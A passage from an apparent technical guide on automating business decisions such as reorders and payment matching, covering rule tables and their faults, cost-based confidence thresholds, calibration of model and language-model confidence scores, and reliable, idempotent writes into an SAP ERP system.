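| 50% to 70% | The software ignores the match | If the match can clear an item, the software raises the score to 70% and shows it to an accountant |
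| 70% to 90% | An accountant sees the match | An accountant sees the match |
| 90% or more | The software posts the match if automatic clearing is on | If the match cannot clear an item, the software lowers the score to 70% and shows it to an accountant |

Lowering the score of a very certain match is a good idea because it lets a plain factual check overrule the model. The check could catch, for example, a match to an invoice that someone has since closed, but it would not catch every confident mistake. If a customer has two open invoices for €500 and the model picks the wrong one, the payment can still clear it. The check and automatic clearing are also separate options, so a company can turn on automatic clearing without the check.

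Once a score has been adjusted to 70%, it only sends the payment to an accountant and no longer gives the model's estimate. A company also needs to keep the original score if it wants to know how often matches with a given score are correct. The 71% in SAP's *Reduce accounts receivable matching effort by 71%* measures the work saved, not how many automatic matches were correct.

### Faults and how they show

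Neither Rule A nor Rule B, as first written, covers an order from an established supplier with a score of 0.90. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) calls this fault a missing rule. The order gets no action, and the distributor may not notice until the product sells out. DMN lets the writer of a table set a default action for such cases, and the sensible default here is to send the order to a buyer.

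Camunda recommends ending a First table with a row that rejects everything the earlier rows have not accepted. That row causes problems under other hit policies. In a Unique table, it overlaps with every other row. In a Priority table that ranks "buyer" above "write", a last row that sends everything to a buyer would always override the others, so the software would never write another order.

Fallback rules may also fail to run when staff expect them to. SAP's fallback rules for bank payments apply only if no regular rule matches. SAP's *Automated Fallback Processing Rules not applied* describes payments that matched a regular rule, but the rule could not post them, so the fallback never ran and the payments stayed unfinished.

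Overlaps are easy to spot in some systems. If a bank payment matches several of SAP's processing rules, the software applies none of them and logs the message quoted in the title of SAP's support note *Bnk stmnt & itm & matches conditions of several rules*. The payment waits until someone fixes the rules, which is inconvenient but does little harm. A First table gives no such message, because the software takes the higher row. The distributor might discover the overlap only when someone in accounts questions an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier.

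Sometimes the software acts on a rule that staff thought they had turned off. SAP's *Automatic Processing of Bank Statement Item Despite Interpretation Algorithm 000* explains why payments cleared unexpected invoices even though the company had chosen "No Interpretation" for the text on the bank statement. The software cleared an invoice because the payment had the same amount as one open invoice. Staff can prevent this by choosing a different posting rule or adding a processing rule that sends such payments to a person.

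Other rules never fire. A broad row high in a First table can keep a narrower row below it from applying. A difference in capitalization can also stop a rule from firing, because Stripe's comparisons of custom text fields are case-sensitive. Some of Stripe's counters stop at a maximum. If a counter of recent payments stops at 5, a rule that blocks customers with more than 5 will never block anyone. Counting how often each rule fires will reveal these faults, but a working rule against a rare kind of fraud may also show zero for months. Running a made-up case that should trigger the rule will show whether it works.

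Missing data can make a table skip a rule meant as a safeguard. Suppose rule B is above rule A in a First table, so that orders from new suppliers go to a buyer. If the supplier's status hasn't loaded when the software checks the order, rule B doesn't match, rule A does, and the order goes out. Wijngaard (2020), in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, reported this weakness to OMG and proposed a new hit policy under which a table would give no answer while missing data left it unclear whether a higher row applied. OMG declined, arguing that the existing policies give the correct result for whatever data they receive.

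That leaves the distributor to test for missing values itself. Stripe provides a function for this because its rules count any comparison with a missing value as false. Even a rule for payments whose email domain is *not* a certain trusted one will skip a payment with no email address. Stripe's *Changes to custom Radar rule evaluation* explains that, before a change planned for May 2024, "domain is not X" did not match a missing domain, but "not (domain is X)" did. Stripe also treats yes-or-no fields as "no" when the information doesn't exist. If the distributor's "new supplier" field worked like that, a supplier with no status on record would count as established.

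A broken model can also produce a number that looks like a real score. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, scores each visit for signs that it comes from a bot, and its customers use the scores in their own blocking rules. During an outage on 18 November 2025, part of Cloudflare's network gave every visit a score of zero, and customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of legitimate visits (Cloudflare, 2025). Whether a zero is harmless depends on the rule. At the distributor, an order with a score of zero would go to a buyer. Red Hat's dispute rule approves any dispute with a risk below the threshold, so if every score were zero, every dispute would be refunded.

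A change of units can cause similar trouble. SAP's scores are percentages, Red Hat's run from 1 to 5, and the distributor's run from 0 to 1. If an update to the distributor's model switched its scores to percentages, a low score of 12% would arrive as 12, far above the 0.975 threshold. The software would then write every order up to €5,000 from an established supplier. A DMN model can catch this mistake by restricting an input to a permitted range. Silver removed the range limits that came with the phone company's model because a new customer's bill might reasonably be higher than any in the training data. The distributor should keep its limit, since a probability can't exceed 1.

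Amounts of money need the same care. Stripe converts currencies before it compares them, so a payment of £900 can exceed a limit of $1,000. A rule that compared only the numbers would let a £4,900 order through under a €5,000 limit. Unit errors often cause a sudden jump in the share of orders written without review, which the distributor can check every day. A cap on the daily total, covered in a later section, would limit the damage.

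### Controlling changes to the rules

SAP promotes its processing rules partly because accounting staff can adopt and test them "without the need for IT involvement". In Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules*, which covers cards that a business issues, a rule takes effect as soon as someone enables it. Staff who handle payments every day often know best what a rule should do, and a company gains from letting them act quickly. But an extra zero can turn a limit of €5,000 into €50,000, and the table will still be valid.

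SAP's software has some protections. Staff must switch off a processing rule's automation before they can edit its conditions, according to an SAP support note. They can also simulate a rule on an item. SAP's *Manage Processing Rules* describes exporting rules as files, for example to move them from a test system to the live one. None of these steps requires anyone to test a change before switching the rule back on.

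Exported files also let a company use version control for its rules, as programmers do for code, keeping every version with the author, date and reason for each change. If the software also records which version handled each order, staff can find all the orders that a bad version affected. They can also restore an old version in an emergency. Cloudflare did this with a file that its scoring model used, after first stopping its own systems from producing and distributing new bad copies. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began.

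A change to database permissions triggered that outage, which shows that a rule layer can change its behaviour without anyone editing a rule. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. Lists that rules refer to need similar checks. A Stripe rule can refer to a list of blocked countries, and anyone who edits the list changes what the rule does. The distributor's list of approved suppliers works the same way, so adding a supplier should need the same approval as changing a rule.

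Before a rule change takes effect, the company can replay past cases under the old and new rules and compare the actions. The distributor could replay a month of recommendations, about 60,000 in all. If a buyer meant to change how a few dozen orders are handled and the replay shows 4,000 differences, the buyer has probably made a mistake. When a business tests a rule that would allow payments, Stripe shows how many of the payments Stripe blocked in the past would have gone through under the new rule.

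However, a replay can't show whether those blocked payments would have been fraudulent. Recent payments can also look legitimate only because nobody has reported the fraud yet. If a company began recording a customer's country last week, a rule that uses the country will match almost nothing in last year's data, then match often once it is live. Made-up test cases fill some of these gaps. The distributor could test an order with a score of exactly 0.975, one worth €5,000.01, and one with no supplier status.

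A second person should also approve the change. In Apache KIE's bank example, business analysts draft the rules in a document, stakeholders approve it, and a designer then copies the rules into the software. Someone also needs to check the copy, because the earlier approval can't catch typing mistakes made while copying. The second person should see the results of the replay as well as the new wording. Otherwise they may do what many of Michigan's investigators did and confirm that a calculation was done correctly without asking whether it was the right calculation to do. At €36 an hour, half a day of checking costs €144, while a single wrong order costs €400.

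Language models can now help write the rules. Trust Swiftly's *Best Stripe Radar Fraud Strategy* quotes Stripe's announcement of a feature that lets users create complex fraud rules in natural language. Staff can test a rule drafted this way on past cases before they approve it, and once approved it runs like any other coded rule.

Problems with a drafted rule often come from what the request left out. "Send large orders from new suppliers to a buyer" doesn't define "large" or "new", and doesn't cover a supplier whose status is missing, so the language model has to fill in the rest. Trust Swiftly, which sells an anti-fraud service, warns that making rules easier to generate sometimes leads to more wrongly blocked payments. That seems plausible, since people who could not have written a rule themselves may not notice its mistakes. They can also ask the model to write test cases, but the tests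 may well repeat a misunderstanding in the rule. A buyer who knows the suppliers and has not seen the draft should write at least some of the tests.

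## Setting the threshold for acting without review

The distributor's rule table writes an order without review if the order scores at least 0.975. This threshold comes from the chance *p* that the recommendation is right, the loss *L* from writing a wrong order, the cost *c* of a review, and the share *r* of errors that a review catches.

### Deriving the threshold

If the software acts alone, the distributor can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*, the chance of a mistake times its cost. If a buyer reviews the order first, the distributor pays *c* whatever happens, and it still loses *L* when the recommendation is wrong and the buyer misses it. That comes to *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

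(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* < *c*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Solving for *p* gives a threshold of 1 − *c*/(*rL*). With a €6 review, a 60% catch rate and a €400 loss, the threshold is 1 − 6/240, or 0.975. If a mistake would cost €20,000, it rises to 0.9995.

Weaker review lowers the threshold. If buyers caught only 30% of errors, it would fall from 0.975 to 0.95, because each €6 review would catch half as many errors. Wrong refusals also lower it. If buyers turned away 2% of good orders at a cost of €62 each, the threshold would be about 0.970. But the formula only compares making a write with and without review, and poor review doesn't make the write any safer. Where a mistake could cost €20,000 and buyers miss most of them, the distributor would do better to improve the review or stop using the model for those orders.

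A single threshold for every case is wrong because *L* varies widely. Dividing both sides of the formula by *r* gives a more practical rule. With the distributor's figures, the software should act alone when (1 − *p*) × *L* is under €10. The rule layer can calculate this for each order from a rough estimate of the loss, such as a quarter of the order's value for ordinary stock and the full value for goods made to order. An order that would lose €50 if wrong then needs a score above 0.80. Oracle's order-correction assistant uses an 80% threshold for both customer names and currencies, which would make sense at these costs only if a wrong currency lost €50.

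### Chow's reject option

The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. A machine that can't tell an 8 from a B can pass the character to a person, which takes work but may do less harm than a wrong guess. C. K. Chow published a paper on optimal character recognition in 1957, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases and showed how the error rate depends on the share rejected.

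*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8, so the machine should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The distributor's scores likewise need to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

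The distributor's formula also accounts for reviewers' mistakes. If its buyers caught every error, the threshold would be 1 − 6/400, or 0.985. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The distributor could likewise set separate thresholds for product groups where its model is known to be too confident.

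### Three policies for one day

Suppose 1,600 of the day's 2,000 recommendations score above the threshold and 1% of them are wrong, while 400 score below it and 11% of those are wrong. That makes 16 errors in the first group and 44 in the second, for the same total of 60 as before.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Wrong orders that get through | Cost of those orders | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
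| Review all 2,000 | €12,000 | 24 | €9,600 | €21,600 |
| Review none | €0 | 60 | €24,000 | €24,000 |
| Review only the 400 | €2,400 | 33.6 | €13,440 | €15,840 |

Reviewing only the 400 lower-scoring orders lets through about ten more wrong orders than full review but costs €5,760 less overall. Checking the 1,600 high-scoring orders would cost €9,600 and prevent only €3,840 of losses, while checking the other 400 costs €2,400 and prevents €10,560. The buyers' job also becomes more manageable, since about eight people could spend ten minutes on each order. One order in nine would contain an error, compared with one in 33 under full review, and the buyers might well catch more than 60% of the errors.

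The 1% is an average across the group. Orders that score just above 0.975 are wrong about 2.5% of the time, and those near 1 are almost never wrong. Many studies instead set a target for the average, such as 95% of automated decisions being right. If the distributor lowered its threshold until 97.5% of automated orders were right, the lowest-scoring of them would be wrong much more often than 2.5% of the time, and reviewing those would have been worth the cost.

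### How the sum can mislead

The saving depends on how well the scores separate wrong orders from correct ones. If more than 40 of the 1,600 high-scoring orders were wrong, reviewing every order would be cheapest. If the scores carried no information, 3% of each group would be wrong, and reviewing only the other 400 orders would cost €23,520, almost as much as reviewing nothing.

The €400 average can also hide rare, very large losses. If one wrong order in a thousand costs €200,000, the average loss rises to about €600 and the threshold to 0.983. But with 16 unreviewed errors a day, such an order would get through about once every two months, so a month's records would probably contain none. Averaging also counts one loss of €200,000 the same as 500 losses of €400, although a company short of cash may survive only the small ones.

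Errors can also occur together. If a failed data transfer sets one warehouse's stock to zero, the model may recommend restocking 300 products and give every order a high score. At €400 per order, that would cost €120,000 in one morning, and probably more, since the warehouse may not have room for the goods.

Asking a model again offers little protection against this kind of error. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models read each document five times. A model often returned the same wrong value every time, so agreement between readings was a poor guide to accuracy. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models from three companies to predict whether coding agents would succeed at a task. All three models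 agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Companies usually count only their own losses in *L*. Suppose the distributor's software wrongly freezes a small workshop's account, costing the distributor €20 in lost margin and the workshop €5,000 in missed jobs. The distributor would set the threshold at 0.5 if it counted only its own loss, and at 0.998 if it counted both. Sending cases to a person can also be unfair. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that if a model is less confident in some languages, a common threshold sends their speakers to human review more often, which can mean longer waits. It recommends reporting the share of cases automated in each language before launch.

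### Testing calibration

To test calibration, the distributor can take past recommendations that the model was not trained on, group them by score, and count how many in each group were right. Of the orders that scored around 0.95, about 95% should be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bands, plus one for answers given with complete certainty. The distributor needs narrower bands around 0.975, because one of those ten would contain every score from 0.9 up to 1.

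Checking the scores in a narrow band takes many orders. If the true error rate is 2.5%, a sample of 100 orders will usually contain zero to five errors. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain 15 to 35, which is enough to expose a badly wrong score. Testing a threshold of 0.9995 takes far more orders. The distributor would need about 6,000 in a row above that threshold, without a mistake, to be 95% sure that their error rate was below 0.05%. It may not place that many high-risk orders in years, so it should send them to a buyer whatever they score.

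The outcomes have to be reliable too. If a buyer's approval counts as proof that an order was right, every error the buyer missed will make the model look better than it is. The distributor could instead compare each order with what the warehouse sold over the following two months.

Two measures summarise the results, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, gives the example of a band that holds 40% of the answers, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, which adds 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02, to the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

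Even a perfectly calibrated model is useless for this purpose unless it gives right recommendations higher scores than wrong ones. If the distributor's model gave every order a score of 0.97, it would have no calibration error, since 97% of the orders are right, but every order would go to a buyer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured the two qualities separately in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They trained a small classifier to predict from a language model's internal state whether its answer was correct. The classifier separated right from wrong answers better than any other method they tried, but its scores were much too low. At a threshold of only 0.53, the accepted answers were 95% correct and made up 62% of the total.

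Scores that are consistently too high or too low are easy to correct. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that level. It cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't separate wrong answers from right ones if both score equally high.

A threshold also needs to be tested on cases that were not used to choose it. In *Zuse* (2026), a threshold chosen to allow 5% errors on one set of decisions allowed 8.9% on another. When the sets were swapped, the threshold allowed only 2.4%, which is safer but sends more cases to people than necessary.

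### What retraining does to the threshold

*Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) warns that a manually set threshold may no longer be valid once the model is updated with new data. The rule still contains the same number, but the new model may give that number to different cases.

A more accurate model can raise costs. Suppose retraining cuts the distributor's wrong recommendations from 60 a day to 50 but also raises the model's confidence scores, so that 1,900 orders now score above 0.975 and 40 of them are wrong. The unreviewed errors cost €16,000, the 100 reviews cost €600, and the four errors that buyers miss cost €1,600. The total is €18,200 a day, €2,360 more than with the old model. Checking only overall accuracy would not reveal this increase.

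Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from data held back from training instead of setting them by hand. The distributor could keep its threshold of 0.975, which depends only on its costs, and refit the curve that converts raw scores into probabilities each time it retrains the model. It should version the model, curve and threshold together, and replay recent orders through all three before release.

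The meaning of a score can also shift without retraining. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six new sets of questions, on which the language model was right 65% of the time instead of 81%. With the threshold still at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. A new product range or an unusual season could have a similar effect for the distributor. Sculley and colleagues recommend routinely comparing predictions with actual results, both overall and for separate groups of cases.

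A company that rents a language model may not control when the model changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a supplier's update can alter the quality of the answers and the calibration. The distributor should keep using the same model version where the supplier allows it, and repeat the calibration test before moving to a new one.

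### Using a language model's stated confidence

A forecasting model usually produces its score as part of its calculation. The easy way to get a score from a language model is to ask how sure it is, and several studies from 2026 tested whether a company can rely on the answer.

Models' stated confidence is usually too high. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones, so subtracting nine points from every score wouldn't fix the problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model had a stated confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%, while Anthropic's was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. Across six companies' models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of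 80% or more.

Confidence estimates are less reliable when they come from agents that carry out long tasks. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed finished code and gave it an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

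Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. One of the newest Google models tested came last, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

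Overconfidence matters less if a model still gives higher confidence to the answers more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving open mathematical problems and solved 10%. But its estimate was higher for a solved problem than for an unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the estimates could still help someone choose which problems to try first. This ranking can also fail. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which used a task about guessing writers' ages, the stated confidence of five out of six models was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Sending only those models' low-confidence answers to reviewers would have misdirected some of the reviewers' effort.

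The most useful studies for a company measured how many decisions it could automate at a given accuracy.

| Study | Material | Required accuracy | Automated using stated confidence | Automated using a purpose-built score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and Vermeersch | Mostly questions about short passages | 95% | 0% | 62% |
| Jothi | Business documents and safety decisions | 95% | 0% | 59–76% |
| Jin and colleagues | Invoices and advertising orders | 90% | 0.1–7% | 49–72% |

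Jothi attributes the zeros to tied confidence scores. Each of the five general language models in that study gave the same top score to between 23% and 67% of its answers. Fewer than 95% of each model's top-scored answers were right, and a threshold cannot separate answers with the same score. At a required accuracy of 90%, two of the five could automate more than 70% of decisions. Jothi was testing models of his own design, partly on documents he had generated, and Alves and Vermeersch used one small language model. A current large model might therefore do better than the results in the table.

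The purpose-built scores use evidence other than the model's own confidence. Jin and colleagues checked whether the text was legible, whether each value was in its usual place on the page, and whether a second model had read the same value. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) combined similar evidence for invoices, and 99.1% of the values in the highest-scoring band were correct, though the test covered only 267 such values. This kind of evidence could be useful for orders too, and the distributor could add the age of the last stock count and the size of the order relative to earlier ones.

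Training can also improve an agent's own estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on whether its attempts at simulated tasks eventually succeeded, which reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. But even an average error of 0.10 is far too large for a threshold of 0.975, where the distributor needs to tell a 2% chance of error from a 4% chance.

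These results are a reason not to put a language model's stated confidence directly into a rule. It can be one input to a score that the company has trained and tested on its own cases. Even then, the automated share may be modest. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues' method cleared 49% of the values when it allowed 10% errors, but only 28% when it allowed 5%.

### Sorting decisions

Alves and Vermeersch suggest a higher accuracy target where an error is costly to reverse, such as a wrong entry in a patient's record, and a lower one where it is cheap to undo, such as a mislabelled support ticket. How quickly someone discovers the error matters as well, because a fault that repeats daily costs about fifteen times as much after a month as after two days. For the distributor, the sorting might look like this:

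| Decision | Loss if wrong | Ease of reversal | Speed of discovery | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder ordinary stock | Low | Easy before dispatch | Days | Act alone above the threshold |
| Match a payment to an invoice | Low | Easy | Weeks | Act alone above the threshold and check a sample |
| Change a selling price | Grows with every sale | Easy for the price, hard for completed sales | Hours if someone watches sales | Act alone only for small changes |
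| Order goods made to measure | High | Hard once production starts | On delivery | A buyer approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Up to the full value of later payments | Hard once the money has gone | When the supplier complains | A person confirms with the supplier |
| Refuse a refund or freeze an account | Mostly falls on the customer | Easy in the records, hard for the customer | Perhaps never | A person decides |

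Slow discovery of errors also undermines the calibration test, because the distributor will count a wrongly refused refund as a correct decision unless the customer complains. The model's scores will then look more reliable than they are, and a high threshold will offer little protection.

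## Sending the decision into the transaction system

Suppose the distributor's model proposes buying 100 valves from an established supplier for €1,500, with a score of 0.98, and the rule layer approves the order without review. The order still has to get from the distributor's decision software into its ERP system. In this example, the distributor runs SAP, whose documentation covers each step.

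### One order, from call to commit

Other programs reach SAP through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of operations they can call. SAP has an older family called BAPIs and a newer family of web APIs, which customers of its public cloud edition use. The BAPI for purchase orders shows the process most clearly because the calling program has to carry out each step itself.

The outside program first needs an account. In the cloud edition, according to SAP's *Setting up Communication Management*, an administrator creates a "communication user" for the program, then an arrangement that specifies which system and user may call which APIs. The administrator can later lock that user to block the program's access.

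The call includes fields such as the supplier, product, quantity and delivery date. Most fields come with a flag that determines whether SAP uses the caller's value or fills in a default from its own settings and records. If the distributor's programmer forgets a flag, SAP may use its own value instead of the one the rule layer approved.

SAP then checks the account's rights. Its documentation, quoted by users of SAP's forum in reply to Bahal's question *BAPI_PO_CHANGE enhancement*, lists four checks, which cover the document type, the purchasing group (the buyer or team responsible), the purchasing organisation and the plant, which can be a warehouse. None of these checks covers the order's value, so an account that may order €1,500 of valves could also order €150,000 of them unless something else stops it.

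SAP's *Implementing the Function Module* requires any BAPI that writes data to make all the checks needed to keep the new record consistent. In an order, these checks should catch a missing supplier or an impossible date, but they won't catch a request for 100 boxes of valves when only 100 valves were needed, because that order is also valid.

The reply contains an order number and a list of messages marked as successes, warnings or errors, but SAP hasn't saved the order yet. Under SAP's *Transaction Model for Developing BAPIs*, the calling program must finish with either a commit, which saves the changes, or a rollback, which discards them. This lets a program combine several calls so that they succeed or fail together.

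In the forum post *bapi_po_create1*, sivakrishna_boddapati describes a reply saying that SAP had created order 40015620, with a warning about the delivery date. The order did not exist, and another user advised calling the commit. SAP's *No document created when using BAPI* describes the same symptom. Another SAP support article describes the opposite case, in which an error message appears in background processing even though the document goes through. A program that treated every error as a failure would send that order again.

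The distributor's software should therefore read the order back after the commit and compare the supplier, quantity, unit and price with what the rule layer approved. This one check catches missing orders, false errors and unwanted defaults.

Customers of the public cloud edition don't have the option of creating draft purchase orders through SAP's web APIs, which create only active ones, according to SAP's *Draft creation of Purchase Orders and RFQs not supported via standard APIs*. If the distributor wants a buyer to see certain orders first, it has to hold them in its own queue or rely on SAP's approval workflow.

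### Checks that a machine's write can miss

The BAPI for creating purchase orders uses the same technology as the purchasing screen, so many of the screen's checks still apply. But some safeguards need a person at the screen. For example, SAP doesn't allow BAPIs to open dialog boxes, because an outside program can't respond to them.

Soft warnings may disappear. SAP's *BAPI warning and information messages* describes messages that a company has set as warnings but that don't appear when a program creates an invoice through the BAPI. A clerk entering the same invoice might have read the warning and stopped. For the warning to affect automated entries, the company has to make it a hard block or test for the same problem in the rule layer. The purchase-order BAPI does return at least some warnings, such as the one about the delivery date in the forum post. Since these arrive before the commit,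 the distributor could roll back any order with a serious warning and send it to a buyer.

SAP can also check whether a supplier's invoice is already in the system. But according to SAP's *BAPI/EDI/API*, the check doesn't run when invoices arrive through a BAPI, another API or electronic data interchange, an older way for companies to exchange documents. An SAP update adds the check for these automatic invoices, but the company also has to set the relevant messages as errors. Without both the update and this setting, the check misses automatic invoices, which are the ones software is most likely to send twice.

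The checks on purchase orders also have gaps. According to the documentation quoted on the forum, the BAPI doesn't check new addresses, so an order may contain a faulty one. SAP also has a support article on changes that go through even though the order item is blocked.

SAP's *Setting Up Flexible Workflows in Purchasing* shows how a company can require approval based on an order's total value, document type, purchasing group and other details. The distributor could give machine-made orders their own document type. SAP's permission check could then limit the software's account to that type, and the workflow could send any such order over €5,000 to a buyer for approval, even if the rule layer had failed to do so.

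In SAP Business ByDesign, a separate ERP product, the approval setting covers only purchase requests that people create by hand. SAP's *Purchase Request is not going for Approval* describes a company that had set up approval but found that a request from an automatic planning run had skipped it. By then, the system had turned the request into a purchase order.

The distributor should test its system instead of relying on the manual, because what the system rejects depends largely on the company's own settings. It could use the software's account in a test system to submit a duplicate invoice, an order with a faulty address, a change to a blocked item and an order above the approval limit. The rule layer needs a check for each of these that the system accepts.

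### Lost replies and duplicate orders

A connection can fail after SAP has committed an order but before the reply arrives. The distributor's software can't distinguish this from a call that never reached SAP. Resending the order may buy the valves twice, but if the software doesn't resend it, the valves may never be ordered.

Suppose all 2,000 daily recommendations lead to a call, and 0.5% of the calls commit but lose their reply. If the software retries those calls without checking whether the order already exists, it creates ten duplicate orders a day, or €15,000 of unwanted purchases. At €400 per wrong order, the duplicates cost the distributor €4,000 a day, adding about a quarter to the €15,840 cost of its cheapest review policy. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because the retries are as likely to duplicate good orders as bad ones.

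SAP describes in a support article how sales orders can be duplicated. An outside system sends an order, network trouble delays the reply, and the system sends the order again. SAP suggests that the caller put its own unique order number in the request, switch to an interface with a field for an external document ID that serves as a unique key, or wait longer for the reply. Waiting longer only makes duplicates rarer, because the reply will never arrive if the connection has broken.

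The first two remedies make the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The OASIS specification *Repeatable Requests Version 1.0* (2020) describes a general method. The caller gives each request a unique ID, often called an idempotency key, and the time it was first sent. The receiver carries out the request and stores the ID with the reply. If the same ID arrives again, the receiver returns the stored reply without carrying out the request again. The distributor's retry would then return the number of the existing valve order instead of creating a second order.

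The time matters because receivers eventually delete old IDs and could otherwise treat a very late retry as a new request. The OASIS method requires the receiver to refuse any request first sent before its stored records begin. SAP's *Settings for Idempotent Services*, which covers an older SAP gateway, gives 6 and 12 hours as typical retention settings for documents and their IDs. If the distributor's software retried a Friday evening call on Monday, the gateway would reject it, and a person or program would have to look for the order before trying again.

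The method also works only if both sides support it. A receiver that doesn't recognise the ID may carry out the request again, so OASIS forbids callers from assuming support. Salesforce's *Prevent Record Duplication with Idempotent Record Writes* describes a similar key for some operations in the company's customer-management software. Because support can vary between operations from the same supplier, the distributor has to check each operation it uses.

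The software must create the key once per decision and save it before the first call. If it makes a new key for every attempt, the key won't prevent duplicate orders. If it calculates the key from the order's contents, two genuine orders for 100 valves on the same day will look like one. No key protects against an overnight forecast that accidentally runs twice, because each run produces its own decision with its own key. Both orders go through unless the software also checks what is already on order.

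### Decisions that have gone stale

If a buyer phones the supplier at 9 a.m. and orders 100 valves, the overnight recommendation is out of date, even though its score is still 0.98.

According to SAP (2020), the contract accounting version of SAP Cash Application has a safeguard that allows a payment to clear automatically only if the proposed receivables (the amounts customers owe) are still open, however high the model's confidence score is.

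The distributor's rule layer should likewise reread the stock, open orders, price and supplier status just before the call. The warehouse sells valves all morning, so the rule layer can't require these values to be unchanged, but it could recalculate how many valves are needed and go ahead only if the result is within, say, 10% of the original quantity. If the change is larger, it would send the case back to the model.

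Recommendations should also expire. If the connection to SAP is down for a day, 2,000 orders may be waiting when it returns. Without an expiry time or a recheck, the software would place them all at once using yesterday's stock figures.

A recheck finds only what has changed. If the stock count was wrong overnight and nobody has corrected it, the order will pass. A buyer could also place the same order in the short gap between the recheck and the write. To prevent that, the ERP system itself would have to test the condition as it saves the order.

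### Writes that stop halfway

Within one SAP system, a program can avoid half-finished work by creating several purchase orders with separate BAPI calls and committing them together. But it can't create an order and then change it before committing. A process that needs both steps has to commit twice, and it can fail between the two commits. A shared commit also doesn't cover other companies' systems, so the distributor could place an order in SAP and then fail to book the transport with a carrier.

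SAP describes a case in which the caller sends several purchase orders in one web request, grouped into one set of changes, and the system creates only the first order and returns a response for that order alone. If the distributor grouped its 2,000 orders in sets of 20, the system could create only 100 of them. The distributor's software should send orders separately, or at least count the order numbers that come back.

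The usual remedy for a process with several steps is to record each one before and after it runs. For the valves, the record might look like this after a crash:

| Step | Key | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the purchase order | V881-1 | Done | Order number received |
| Book transport | V881-2 | Sent, no reply | Unknown |
| Add the delivery to the warehouse calendar | V881-3 | Not started | None |

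When the software restarts, it skips the first step, repeats the second with the same key, and carries out the third. If the carrier has no lorry available, the software can't finish the process and needs a planned way to offset the effects of the first step, which is called compensation.

Agents make resuming after a crash harder because a language model may give a different answer the second time. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027), released in October 2026, proposes logging every model output and tool response. After a crash, the software would reuse the logged results up to the point of failure instead of calling the model again. Without the log, an agent that ordered 100 valves before the crash might request 120 afterwards. If it used the old key, the receiver could reject the new request or return the reply to the original one, since the OASIS method allows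 either. If the receiver returned the original reply, the agent might book transport for 120 valves when the supplier was sending 100.

### Two processes, one record

Suppose two automated processes read the valve order at the same moment, one to postpone the delivery and the other to increase the quantity. The first saves the new date, and then the second saves the whole order with the new quantity and the old date. SAP accepts both writes, so the postponement is lost.

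A lock lets only one process work on a record at a time. Any other process that tries gets an error, which may involve a record it wasn't trying to change. In SAP's *Error "Error setting delivery date*, a program can't change the delivery date on a sales order because another user or program is processing a purchase requisition. The program should retry after increasingly long pauses and pass the case to a person if the lock remains.

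A version check catches conflicting changes without making anyone wait. SAP's *How to add if-match in a API call* explains that SAP returns a version label, called an ETag, when a program reads a record. The program sends this label back in the If-Match header with its change. If another process has changed the record in the meantime, the labels differ and the system refuses the write. The program can then read the new version and decide again.

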